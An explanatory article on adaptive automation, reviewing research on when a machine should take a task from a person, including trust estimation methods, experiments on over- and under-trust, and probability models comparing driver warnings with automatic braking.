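# When an automation system should take over work from a person: allocating tasks by estimated trust and reliability

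## What does it mean for a machine to take over a task?

In adaptive automation, a machine changes during operation which tasks it does and which it leaves to a person. Engineers have worked on the idea since the 1970s, first for aircraft cockpits and later for ships, power plants and cars. Driving supplies the simplest case. The car ahead brakes hard, and the driver behind it is distracted and has not touched the pedal. Sensors in the following car register both facts. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use this situation to ask how far a computer may go on its own initiative. It could:

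- do nothing, and leave the driver to notice;
- show the shrinking gap on the dashboard;
- sound a warning;
- apply the brakes, but let the driver override them;
- apply the brakes and ignore the driver.

Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish overridable from absolute control in a different manoeuvre, where a driver starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. Under "soft protection" the steering wheel stiffens, but the driver can still turn it. Under "hard protection" the driver's steering has no effect for a while. The same choice arises with brakes. Timing also matters. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, describe a car that sounds an alert and brakes only if the driver has not responded within two seconds, one that alerts and brakes at the same moment, and one that brakes and notifies the driver some seconds later.

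A display or a warning is a weak intervention. It may change what the driver does, but the braking remains the driver's job, and nothing happens unless the driver notices the signal, believes it and has time to act. Automatic braking is a strong intervention, because it reassigns the job. This holds even when the driver can override the brakes, since the car acts first and the driver has to act to undo it. A takeover is a transfer of this kind, from person to machine, that the machine initiates. A transfer in the other direction is handing back. (Research on automated driving often uses "take-over" the opposite way, for a driver who resumes control from the car.)

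### Who does what

In engineering, function allocation means deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. Its usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a research plan for American air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. Their comparison of people with the machines of the day became known as the Fitts list.

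| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | reacting quickly, and applying large forces smoothly |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising and changing procedure | holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
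| inductive reasoning | doing many things at once |
| judgment | |

Fitts and his colleagues rightly cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and machines now routinely recognise patterns and reason inductively. Another proposal in the same chapter, that machines should monitor people, has held up better and is closer to the idea of a takeover. The group held that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity and sometimes fall asleep. A person whose only job is to watch an automatic system may therefore not be alert enough to step in when it fails. They suggested reversing the usual arrangement, with equipment that would, for instance, make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They had some laboratory evidence on inattention, but they still listed the claim about monitoring as a hypothesis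 to test, and the chairman of the sponsoring committee noted in the foreword that readers might dispute it.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reviews three traditional strategies that the engineer William Rouse distinguished. *Comparison allocation*, which the Fitts list supports, gives each function to whichever party does it better. *Leftover allocation* automates everything engineers know how to automate and leaves the rest to the person. *Economic allocation* automates a function only where that costs less than hiring someone to do it.

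Leftover and economic allocation take no account of the operator. Inagaki points out that operators may not even be able to tell which functions they are responsible for. Comparison allocation does consider the person, but critics have found the Fitts list too general and lacking in numbers. Thomas Sheridan objected that using the list properly requires data about the particular context, and that such data mostly do not exist. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the comparison altogether, arguing that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare because automating a job changes it and creates new human strengths and weaknesses.

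de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list against most of this. They read it as a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers tend to make, and they argue that it captures the main regularity: people automate a function when the machine does it better. More elaborate methods fit particular cases more closely but lose generality, and many have never left the laboratory.

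*Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) gives the list's defenders some support. In the experiment, 26 people worked with a robot arm on a simulated surface-finishing task, moving a tool to damaged spots and pressing down to remove the damage. When the person positioned the tool and the robot supplied the force, in line with the list, participants damaged less of the intact surface than with the roles reversed, and they found the work less physically demanding and less frustrating. Losing control of position reduced their sense of autonomy far more than losing control of force did, which a comparison of abilities alone would not have predicted. The sample was small, young and mostly male, and each allocation stayed fixed throughout a trial.

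### Who does what, and when

All three traditional strategies fix the allocation at the design stage, which is their most important limitation for takeovers. A person who outperforms a machine at nine in the morning may not do so after ten hours of work, or with two seconds to decide. Inagaki concludes that designers have to ask "who does what and when", and gives the example of an aircraft. Pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during takeoff. In the climb they may keep the lateral part and leave the vertical part to the automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take one back. If the allocation were permanent, the designer would have to automate both functions, neither, only the lateral or only the vertical, and no airline could work sensibly with any of these options.

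Rouse and his colleagues reached the same conclusion by accident. In 1974 they were working at the University of Illinois on an Air Force project to put artificial intelligence in the cockpit, and were mainly trying to get the technology to work. They found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The Fitts list did not help, since either could often do the task acceptably. Their insight, which Rouse later described as simple, was that such a task did not have to be assigned permanently to either one.

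Once an allocation can change, it matters whether the person and the computer share a task or trade it. Sheridan and William Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, and de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, apply it to cars. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds a guiding force to the steering wheel while the driver steers. They trade control when they work on the same task at different times. A car can do both at once, sharing the steering with the driver while adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead, controls the speed alone. De Winter and colleagues count warnings as neither, because the person still has to make the decision and carry it out. Emergency braking is traded control that the system initiates. A takeover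 is therefore a trade, which raises the questions of when the trade happens, in which direction, and who decides.

The last of these questions separates adaptable from adaptive automation. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, define the terms for pilots. In adaptable automation the pilot raises or lowers the degree of automation to suit the conditions, while in adaptive automation the system makes the adjustment, using measurements of the pilot or the flight. A change of allocation does not by itself make a system adaptive. Inagaki describes a crew that has set up an automatic landing when the controller, because of a strong wind, sends them to the opposite runway, which has no equipment for one. The crew must now fly the approach by hand over mountains. This is not adaptive automation, because the task was not reallocated by a rule meant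 to make performance better or safer.

Adaptable automation keeps the person in charge, but Rouse noted early on that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it, and that someone with enough capacity to instruct and supervise an aid could probably manage without one. In an extreme case, a distracted driver who has not seen the brake lights ahead will not press a button to ask for braking. Adaptive automation removes the need to ask, but it requires a trigger, which is a measured condition that causes the allocation to change, and the machine can get the measurement wrong. Most of the triggers that researchers have tried concern workload, performance or specific events such as an engine failure, while trust is a less common candidate.

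### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice. Lee and See separate the two because trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. A driver who brakes manually therefore does not necessarily distrust the automatic brakes.

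Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper is the source of the standard names for reliance that goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. These errors often, though not always, involve a mismatch between trust and what the automation can do. Over-trust is more trust than the automation's performance warrants, and under-trust is less. Trust can match performance on average but not in a given case. For example, a driver's confidence in automatic brakes may be about right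 in general but too high in thick fog.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many false alarms to designers who ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, and one situation in a thousand is an emergency. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are emergencies, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are safe, but about 999 of them set off the alarm, so only about one alarm in eleven is genuine. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise the detector as 99% accurate, yet an operator is right to expect the next alarm to be false, even if ignoring it would be reckless.

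### Trust as a reason to move the task

Lee and See, like Parasuraman and Riley, look mainly to better design and training to correct these mismatches. A more drastic response is to reassign the task. If the person under-trusts the automation, the machine takes over the task, because it would do the work better than the person, who would otherwise leave it unused. If the person over-trusts it, the machine hands the task back, because the person has stopped checking something that needs checking. The case for such a strong intervention is clearest with under-trust, because a warning would come from the system the person distrusts, and a driver who has learned to ignore the alarm will probably ignore it again.

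Handing a task back to an over-trusting person is harder to justify, at least in an emergency. Inagaki and colleagues put 20 students in a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control, whose ordinary braking was not enough when the car ahead stopped sharply. By the third trial without alerts, the students took 1.62 seconds on average to brake. After a run of correct alerts, this fell to 1.29 seconds. When the system then failed to give an alert, the average rose to 2.63 seconds, because the students had come to wait for one. The miss made them more vigilant, but their ratings of the system soon recovered. Inagaki and colleagues concluded that cars need a technical backup and went on to study automatic emergency braking. They treat a driver's over-trust as a reason for the machine to do more. A system could follow both prescriptions by handing tasks back only in quiet periods, when a person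 has time to resume them. A rule that returned the task to every over-trusting driver would sometimes return it to the drivers least prepared to take over.

Either transfer requires estimates of both the person and the machine. For the person, the system has to estimate how much they trust the automation, which no sensor measures directly, and how well they would do the task, since under-trust in a mediocre machine is a poor reason to displace a competent operator. For the machine, it has to estimate reliability, the share of cases of a given kind that the machine gets right, and preferably whether the machine is right in the case at hand. The machine usually has to supply these figures itself, and errors in them distort its assessment of the person. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and a driver expects exactly that. If the system estimates its own reliability at 95%, it will treat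 the driver's accurate judgment as under-trust and, under the rule, take over the task.

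## How can a system tell that a person trusts it too little or too much?

A system has to infer trust from something it can observe. The cheapest evidence is whether the person uses the automation or does the job by hand. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, built a detection rule on that choice, using three probabilities:

- P(auto), the probability that the system succeeds at the task, which is its reliability;
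- P(trust), the user's estimate of P(auto), which is their trust;
- P(manual), the probability that the user succeeds when working alone.

Since the system cannot observe P(trust), Okamura and Yamada ask only whether it lies above or below P(manual):

- Over-trust: P(trust) > P(manual), and P(manual) > P(auto).
- Under-trust: P(trust) < P(manual), and P(manual) < P(auto).

A person who hands the task to the machine presumably thinks the machine would do it better than they would, and a person who keeps it presumably thinks the opposite. The system estimates which of them would actually do better from its sensor models and the difficulty of the task under current conditions. Suppose the machine succeeds 88% of the time and the person 83%, and the person works by hand. Their estimate of the machine's success rate must then be below 83%, which is more than five points too low. The system cannot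 tell from this choice whether the estimate is 80% or 20%.

The rule also does not detect errors in trust that leave the user's choice unchanged. A user who thinks the same machine is right 99% of the time trusts it too much, but is still correct to use it. Ignoring this error makes sense for allocating the task, but the user may check the machine's work too rarely.

The rule's weak point is that it infers trust from people's choices, which also depend on self-confidence and effort. Someone who succeeds 83% of the time but believes the figure is 95% will refuse a machine that succeeds 88% of the time, even if they judge the machine's reliability correctly, and the rule will classify this as under-trust. Effort can cause the opposite error. Suppose a success is worth 10 points, the effort of working by hand subtracts 1 point, the person succeeds 79% of the time and the machine 75%. Manual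 work is then worth 6.9 points on average and the machine 7.5, so a well-informed person will use the machine even though it is less accurate, and the rule will classify this as over-trust. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge this and suggest comparing expected utilities instead of probabilities, but they leave open how to find the utilities.

### The drone experiment

To test the rule, Okamura and Yamada had 70 people fly a simulated drone past 24 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road for potholes or inspected the image themselves. The weather changed after every eight checkpoints. Automatic inspection was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm. In a preliminary test, 32 other people who inspected the images themselves were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a thunderstorm, so the automation was a slightly better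 choice in good weather and a much worse one in a storm. An indicator displayed the automation's reliability throughout, but participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct.

Two groups had good weather, then a storm, then good weather again. The other two had a storm, then good weather, then another storm. In each pair, one group received a cue when the current choice and at least one of the previous two met the definition of over-trust or under-trust. The cue was a text balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea." The table gives the share of inspections each group did by hand.

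| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good; no cue (17 people) | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good; cue (18 people) | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm; no cue (21 people) | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm; cue (14 people) | 45% | 22% | 71% |

In the first weather order, participants without the cue barely reacted when the storm arrived, even though the indicator showed the drop in reliability. Those with the cue more than doubled their manual inspections. The effect sizes were 0.01 without the cue and 0.28 with it in the first order, and 0.24 and 0.53 in the second. These are values of partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation that the weather period explains after setting aside stable differences between people.

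The evidence is better for over-trust than for under-trust. In the second order, people without the cue also shifted towards the automation when the weather cleared, though less. Okamura and Yamada tested for changes within each group but did not directly compare the groups with and without the cue, so the size of the cue's effect remains uncertain. Even with the cue, participants in the first order gave half their storm inspections to a detector that was no better than chance.

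Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, explains why a cue might work where a reliability display does not. People revise their trust when they see new evidence, but someone who always behaves the same way doesn't collect any. The dissertation also applies the method to a continuous task, in which a person and an autopilot navigate a drone together, and reports that it works there too. Okamura's monitoring program only makes suggestions, because the person is responsible for the outcome and keeps the final decision. A system that took over would need a more accurate detection rule, because a mistaken takeover is harder to ignore than a mistaken cue.

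A system can misjudge a person's trust when it ignores individual differences. The experiment used one average figure for everybody's manual skill. A participant who could spot potholes 92% of the time in good weather would have been right to refuse the automation, but refusing would still have triggered the cue.

### Right on average and wrong in the case at hand

On a drone flight with good weather, then a storm, then good weather again, the automation is right about 75% of the time overall. A participant who expected 75% accuracy throughout would be perfectly calibrated on average. But with typical manual skill, they would do all 24 inspections by hand, including the 16 in good weather that the automation does better.

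The same thing can happen with single items. Suppose a machine is right on seven of ten items, and a person expects this and relies on it for seven.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person relies on it | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Person does not rely on it | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The totals match, but the person misjudged the machine on four items, following it twice when it was wrong and rejecting it twice when it was right. A questionnaire about the machine in general would not reveal these mistakes.

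A takeover concerns a single case, so average trust is a poor guide to it. However, it is harder to judge whether trust is appropriate in a single case, because nobody knows beforehand whether the machine will succeed. A system can only estimate the probability of success for each case. Relying on a machine with an 88% chance of success is reasonable even when it fails, so one bad outcome does not prove that the trust was misplaced.

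### Asking, sensing and tracking

A system can ask people how much they trust it instead of inferring trust from their choices. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 consecutive problems with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The ratings predicted how participants responded to the advice that followed. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the three settings, the correlation between trust level and the rate of switching to the assistant's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations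 compare averages at each trust level, so they overstate how well a rating predicts any single decision.

Self-report, which means asking people to rate their own trust, needs no training data for a new person. But it interrupts the work, and a driver two seconds from a collision has no time to answer.

A system can use physiological signals to estimate trust without interrupting the person. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, recorded brain waves and skin conductance while people judged reports from a simulated car's obstacle sensor. The sensor was always right in some blocks of trials and right half the time in others. Classifiers that used the same 12 signal features for everyone distinguished trust from distrust with a mean accuracy of 71%. Choosing features separately for each person raised mean accuracy to 79%.

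Those figures are probably optimistic. Akash and colleagues labelled every moment in a reliable block as trust and every moment in a faulty block as distrust, so a classifier could score well by detecting anything that differed between the blocks, such as irritation at being told "incorrect". They also cut the recordings into one-second windows that overlapped by half and split them at random, so some test windows contained data the classifier had trained on. Even the "general" model used only the same list of features for everyone. Each participant still needed a classifier trained on their own recordings, so the study does not show that a trained classifier would work on someone new.

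The general model recognised distrust in 75 to 79% of cases but trust in only about 65%, so it often mistook trust for distrust. Akash and colleagues considered this error fairly harmless in a machine meant to build trust, but it would cause unwarranted takeovers in one that takes tasks away from distrustful people.

A third approach tracks trust over time from the history of the interaction. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five such methods. One is a filter that keeps a running score between −1 and 1. It moves the score part of the way towards 1 after each correct piece of advice and part of the way towards −1 after each error. If it moves 30% of the way each time, two correct pieces of advice raise the score from 0 to 0.51, and one error then lowers it to about 0.06. They fitted their methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. The filter's scores correlated at 0.43 with the trust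 that people reported, and the best method, a regression model, reached a correlation of 0.51.

The filter did nearly as well on the new sessions as on the old ones, so it carries over to new people, but its performance is weak. No method scored above 0.5 on F1 for detecting moments of low or high trust. F1 combines missed moments with false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect detection. The trackers also required feedback after every problem on whether the assistant had been right, which few workplaces can provide.

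Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use a contextual bandit instead of modeling the person's state of mind. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses among options based on a description of the situation, then adjusts its later choices according to the reward it observes. Theirs takes in the facts of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the team's provisional decision, and estimates the best answer. It marks an opinion as one to trust only if it agrees with that answer. Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration as the difference between the reward a team could have earned and what it did earn.

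They ran three bandit algorithms on records from earlier studies of speed dating, defendants on release and colonoscopy, and report rewards 10 to 38% higher. On the colonoscopy data, with one point added for a correct diagnosis and one subtracted for an error, doctors working with AI had scored 5,979 out of a possible 8,619, and the best algorithm scored about 7,858. But the worst scored about 4,380, and a different algorithm did best on each dataset, so choosing one in advance could easily have made results worse than the doctors' own. The method pools data across people, so it doesn't need a separate model for each new person, but it needs prompt and accurate feedback on outcomes. Nobody in these studies saw the algorithms' recommendations, so the gains depend on the assumption that people would have followed them.

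### Estimating how good the person is

Okamura and Yamada's rule needs P(manual) as well as trust, and asking people how confident they are is an unreliable way to get it. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, ran a small study in which participants' confidence had no statistical relation to their accuracy. They therefore modelled each person's chance of being right on a given case. The task was to predict from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The method has four steps:

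1. The person makes 20 predictions without help.
2. A program fits a decision tree to those predictions and turns it into if-then rules.
3. The person corrects any rules that do not match how they think.
4. For a new case, the program finds the ten most similar past cases with known answers, applies the person's rules to them and counts how often the rules are right.

Less similar cases carry less weight, and the remaining weight goes to an estimate of 50%. If the rules get eight of the ten cases right but each case carries only half weight, the estimate is 65% rather than 80%.

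In a test with 30 people, the edited rules predicted 81% of their later decisions, against 78% for the unedited rules, so the third step added little. Estimated and actual accuracy correlated at 0.48. The most useful test covered cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Comparing the two estimates picked the right party in 76% of these cases, against 67% for checking only whether the AI's confidence passed a threshold.

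A larger experiment with 293 people put the estimates to use. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people working alone managed 72%. Showing them the AI's confidence left them at 72%. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of using both estimates:

- displaying them side by side, which brought accuracy to 76%;
- asking for the person's own answer first whenever the person was the likelier to be right, which brought it to 77%;
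- withholding the AI's answer in those cases, which brought it to 75%.

Only the second was a statistically significant improvement on showing the AI's confidence. The gains came from cases where the AI was wrong, which suggests that the methods reduced over-trust but did little about under-trust. Withholding the answer comes closest to reallocating the task, but when the hidden advice was correct, people did worse than under the other two methods. A quarter of the participants who saw the two estimates said they ignored them.

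Every new person must make 20 decisions before the system can use this approach. It suits tasks that a few written rules can describe, but pilots and surgeons rely on much that they could not write down as rules.

### Adapting to trust

If trust ratings predict mistakes, a system can change its behaviour when the ratings are high or low. In Srinivasan and Thomason's work, the assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust fell below 5 out of 10, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. They counted only cases where the person and the assistant initially disagreed. The supporting reasons made people reject good advice 13 to 31% less often when trust was low, and the opposing reasons made them accept bad advice 10 to 23% less often when trust was high. Final decisions became more accurate in both situations.

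Timing accounted for much of the benefit. Explanations shown on every problem helped less, and the doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations. A compulsory ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A false message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low. The combined explanations also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, raising accuracy at moments of low or high trust from 58% to 68%.

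These interventions depend on how much a person trusts the assistant, not on whether that trust is warranted. A trust rating of 9 triggers the counter-explanation whether the assistant is right 64% or 99% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may not be a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. A crude threshold is tolerable here because an unneeded explanation wastes a few seconds. Reassigning the task on the same threshold would take work from people whose low trust was justified.

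### Putting both sides on one scale

To act on whether a person's trust is appropriate, a system has to compare that trust with the machine's trustworthiness, and the two scores must mean the same thing. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) shows how easily they can fail to. It tests a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal work, and scores human trust and machine trustworthiness from 0 to 1 after each exchange. The human score starts from a questionnaire, then depends mainly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and also on the user's ratings. The machine score starts from the language model's result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A hidden observer then enters positive or negative evidence about each answer, and sometimes plants a flaw in one. A gap between the scores larger than a set threshold counts as over-trust or under-trust.

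The table follows one participant without legal training, for whom the threshold was 0.06.

| Step | Event | Human trust | Machine score | Gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questionnaire and exam score | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Under-trust |
| 3 | Observer plants a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 | Under-trust |
| 4 | Participant's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Over-trust |
| 5 | Observer plants another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Over-trust |
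| 6 | Participant reacts | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Over-trust |
| 8 | Chatbot corrects its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 | Calibrated |
| 9 | Participant spots an inconsistency | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 | Under-trust |
| 10 | Chatbot explains | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 | Calibrated |

The session opened in under-trust before the participant had typed a word. The 0.925 measured general knowledge and not skill at this legal task, while the 0.658 summarised a person's attitudes on a seven-point scale. All 15 participants started from the same machine score, and none had a human score above 0.746, so all 15 began as under-trusting. A system that took over whenever it detected under-trust would have removed every one of them from the task at the outset. (Machines that misjudge their own correctness later in the work are the subject of the next section but one.)

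The large gap at step 5 is also partly an artefact. The machine score fell when the observer planted the flaw, before the participant had seen the answer, and the human score could change only at the next step. A takeover at step 5 would have penalised the participant for missing a flaw that had not yet appeared on the screen.

Adjusting the threshold did not solve these problems. Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for legal work so that the system would react most readily there, but legal sessions triggered it least often because their gaps happened to be smaller. They conclude that a single difference between two scores does not show where the disagreement comes from, and that the system should keep the evidence behind each score.

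### Is trust the right thing to estimate?

A system could avoid several of these difficulties by not estimating trust. It can observe directly when a person relies on it and often learns the outcome later, so it could use this information to learn which allocation works best. Henrique and Santos's bandit algorithm comes close to doing this.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to trust as a target on broader grounds. Calibrating trust presupposes a correct answer to judge the machine by, a fixed set of options and a stable goal. Many decisions in medicine, law or finance lack these, and asking only whether to trust the machine's recommendation leaves out the hard part, which is working out the options and goals. Their argument does not support using outcomes as the target instead, because they hold that a well-made decision can still turn out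 badly. They also accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Finding a pothole is well defined, and braking for a stopped car mostly is. Advising on a legal dispute often is not, which gives a designer reason to be wary of trust-based takeovers there even if the measurements improve.

The best argument against learning from reliance alone is that trust changes, and reliance changes with it. Srinivasan and Thomason make this point against an earlier bandit method, which assumed that a person's response to a given kind of help stays stable. If the assistant has just misled someone, that person will treat its next recommendation differently, but a record of past choices is slow to reflect the change. Estimating trust also helps the system choose a remedy. One person may refuse the automation because they distrust it, and another because they overestimate their own skill.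 Evidence about the machine's reliability would help only the first.

How much a system needs a measure of trust depends on when it has to act. At a pothole checkpoint, the system can already see the person's choice, so it can compare the two chances of success without measuring trust separately. A car that must either sound an alarm or brake has to act before it can observe the driver's choice, so it must predict whether the driver will heed the alarm. That prediction depends partly on the driver's trust in the alarm, but the trackers that could estimate this trust still miss many important moments.

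## When does taking over beat giving a warning?

A warning helps only if the driver heeds it, so automatic braking would be the obvious choice if the car never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan built a probability model to compare warning with braking when the car can make both kinds of mistake. They analysed a missing action, where the driver fails to brake, and a wrong action, where the driver starts to move into the path of a faster car in the next lane.

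### A missing action: braking

In the model, the traffic is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either acting (A), which here means braking, or not acting (NA). Quotation marks show the computer's classification, which may be wrong, so "U" means that the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe. The computer checks the traffic first and does nothing more if it classifies the traffic as "S". If it classifies the traffic as "U", it checks the driver, and it intervenes only if it classifies the driver as "NA".

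Five probabilities describe how well this works. The vertical bar means "given that".

- h = P("U" | U), the chance that the computer recognises a real hazard;
- f = P("U" | S), the chance that it sees a hazard in safe traffic;
- n = P("NA" | NA), the chance that it recognises that the driver is not braking;
- e = P("NA" | A), the chance that it overlooks braking already under way;
- r, the chance that a warned driver responds and avoids the accident.

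To intervene in a real emergency, the computer must recognise both the hazard and the driver's inaction. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two judgments fail independently, so the chance that both are right is h × n. They also assume that the brakes and the warning work once the computer triggers them. Automatic braking then prevents the accident, while a warning prevents it only if the driver responds.

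| True state | Result | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver not braking | Accident prevented | h × n × r | h × n |
| Unsafe, driver braking | Unnecessary intervention | h × e | h × e |
| Safe, driver not braking | Inappropriate intervention | f × n | f × n |

Since r cannot exceed 1, braking prevents at least as many accidents as warning, and it prevents more unless every driver responds. This is true no matter how poor the sensors are, because their errors reduce the number of accidents prevented by the same proportion in both cases.

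The two designs also err equally often, because the computer reaches its conclusion in the same way in both and they differ only in whether it then warns the driver or brakes. The consequences of an error are less similar. When the driver is already braking, a redundant warning may confuse or annoy them, and redundant braking may slow the car a little harder than they expected. This error should be rare, since a car can easily detect whether the driver is braking. Intervening when traffic is safe is a more serious error. A false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust in the system, but false braking can cause a rear-end collision.

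### A wrong action: changing lane

With a lane change, the computer works in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the next lane is clear. Here A means that the driver is changing lanes or about to, and U means that changing lanes would be dangerous. Let a = P("A" | A) be the chance that the computer detects a real lane change, and b = P("A" | NA) the chance that it reports one when the driver is neither changing lanes nor about to.

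The computer can give a warning or apply either soft protection (which the driver can override by pushing harder on the wheel) or hard protection (which the driver cannot override). Let r be the chance that a warning makes the driver give up a dangerous lane change, and s the chance that soft protection does.

| True state | Result | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
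| Changing lanes, unsafe | Accident prevented | a × h × r | a × h × s | a × h |
| Changing lanes, safe | Inappropriate intervention | a × f | a × f | a × f |
| Staying in lane, next lane safe | Unnecessary intervention | b × f | b × f | b × f |
| Staying in lane, next lane unsafe | Unnecessary intervention | b × h | b × h | b × h |

Hard protection prevents the most accidents, for the same reason that automatic braking does. The model does not show whether soft protection works better than a warning, because that depends on whether drivers yield more readily to a stiff wheel than to an alarm.

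When the computer mistakes a safe lane change for a dangerous one, the driver loses the opportunity under hard protection, has to push harder under soft protection, and hears a false alarm under a warning. Soft protection therefore seems like a good compromise, but a driver who has failed to see an approaching car may push through the resistance, just as a driver who knows the lane is clear will, because both believe it is clear. The two will act differently only if the resistance makes them look again.

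In the last two rows of the table, an unnecessary warning is worse than unnecessary protection, which reverses the usual order. If the driver is not changing lanes, the warning is a nuisance, but the driver may never notice the protection because the steering wheel feels stiff only when turned. Inagaki and Sheridan add that this advantage disappears if a sound accompanies the protection. It would also disappear if the driver suddenly had to swerve around something in the road.

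These errors matter more for lane changes than for braking. A car can measure pressure on the brake pedal, but it has to infer an intention to change lanes before the driver acts on it, so b may be fairly large.

### Adding base rates and costs

Inagaki and Sheridan compare how often each design succeeds and errs, and they discuss the consequences qualitatively. Choosing between the designs also requires knowing how common real emergencies are and how serious each error is. The illustrative calculation below adds both to the braking case, using invented numbers.

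Suppose the computer's inferences are "U" and "NA", and it must now either warn or brake. Let p be the probability that both inferences are right, meaning the hazard is real and the driver is failing to respond. Let C be the loss from an accident, and let d be the extra loss from a false braking compared with a false warning.

- If the computer is right, braking prevents the accident, while a warning leaves a chance of 1 − r that it happens. Braking therefore saves (1 − r)C on average.
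- If the computer is wrong, braking costs d more than warning.

Braking is better when p(1 − r)C is greater than (1 − p)d, which rearranges to:

p > d / (d + (1 − r)C)

Suppose the computer recognises 95% of hazards and 99% of cases in which the driver is not braking, and wrongly detects a hazard in one of every thousand safe episodes. Suppose also that 70% of warned drivers respond in time. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%, of the accidents that inattentive drivers would otherwise have. Warnings prevent 70% of those, or 66% of the total.

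Suppose also that one driving episode in 100,000 contains a hazard that the driver has missed, and that in the others the road is safe and the driver is not braking. Over 100,000 episodes, the computer will intervene correctly about 0.94 times and wrongly about 99 times, so less than 1% of its interventions will be correct. Parasuraman and Riley described this effect of rare events for alarms in general, and *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) drew attention to it in cars.

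Compared with warnings, braking prevents 0.28 more accidents per missed hazard, but it replaces 99 false warnings with 99 false brakings. Braking is worthwhile only if d is less than about 1/350 of C. If one false braking in 350 caused a rear-end collision as bad as the accidents the system was meant to prevent, the advantage over warnings would disappear.

The limit on d changes considerably with the assumptions.

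| Assumptions | False brakings per missed hazard | Braking is better if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 99 | C/350 |
| 95% of warned drivers respond | 99 | C/2,100 |
| 10% of warned drivers respond | 99 | C/120 |
| False hazards ten times rarer | 9.9 | C/35 |
| False hazards ten times commoner, and 10% of warned drivers respond | 990 | C/1,200 |

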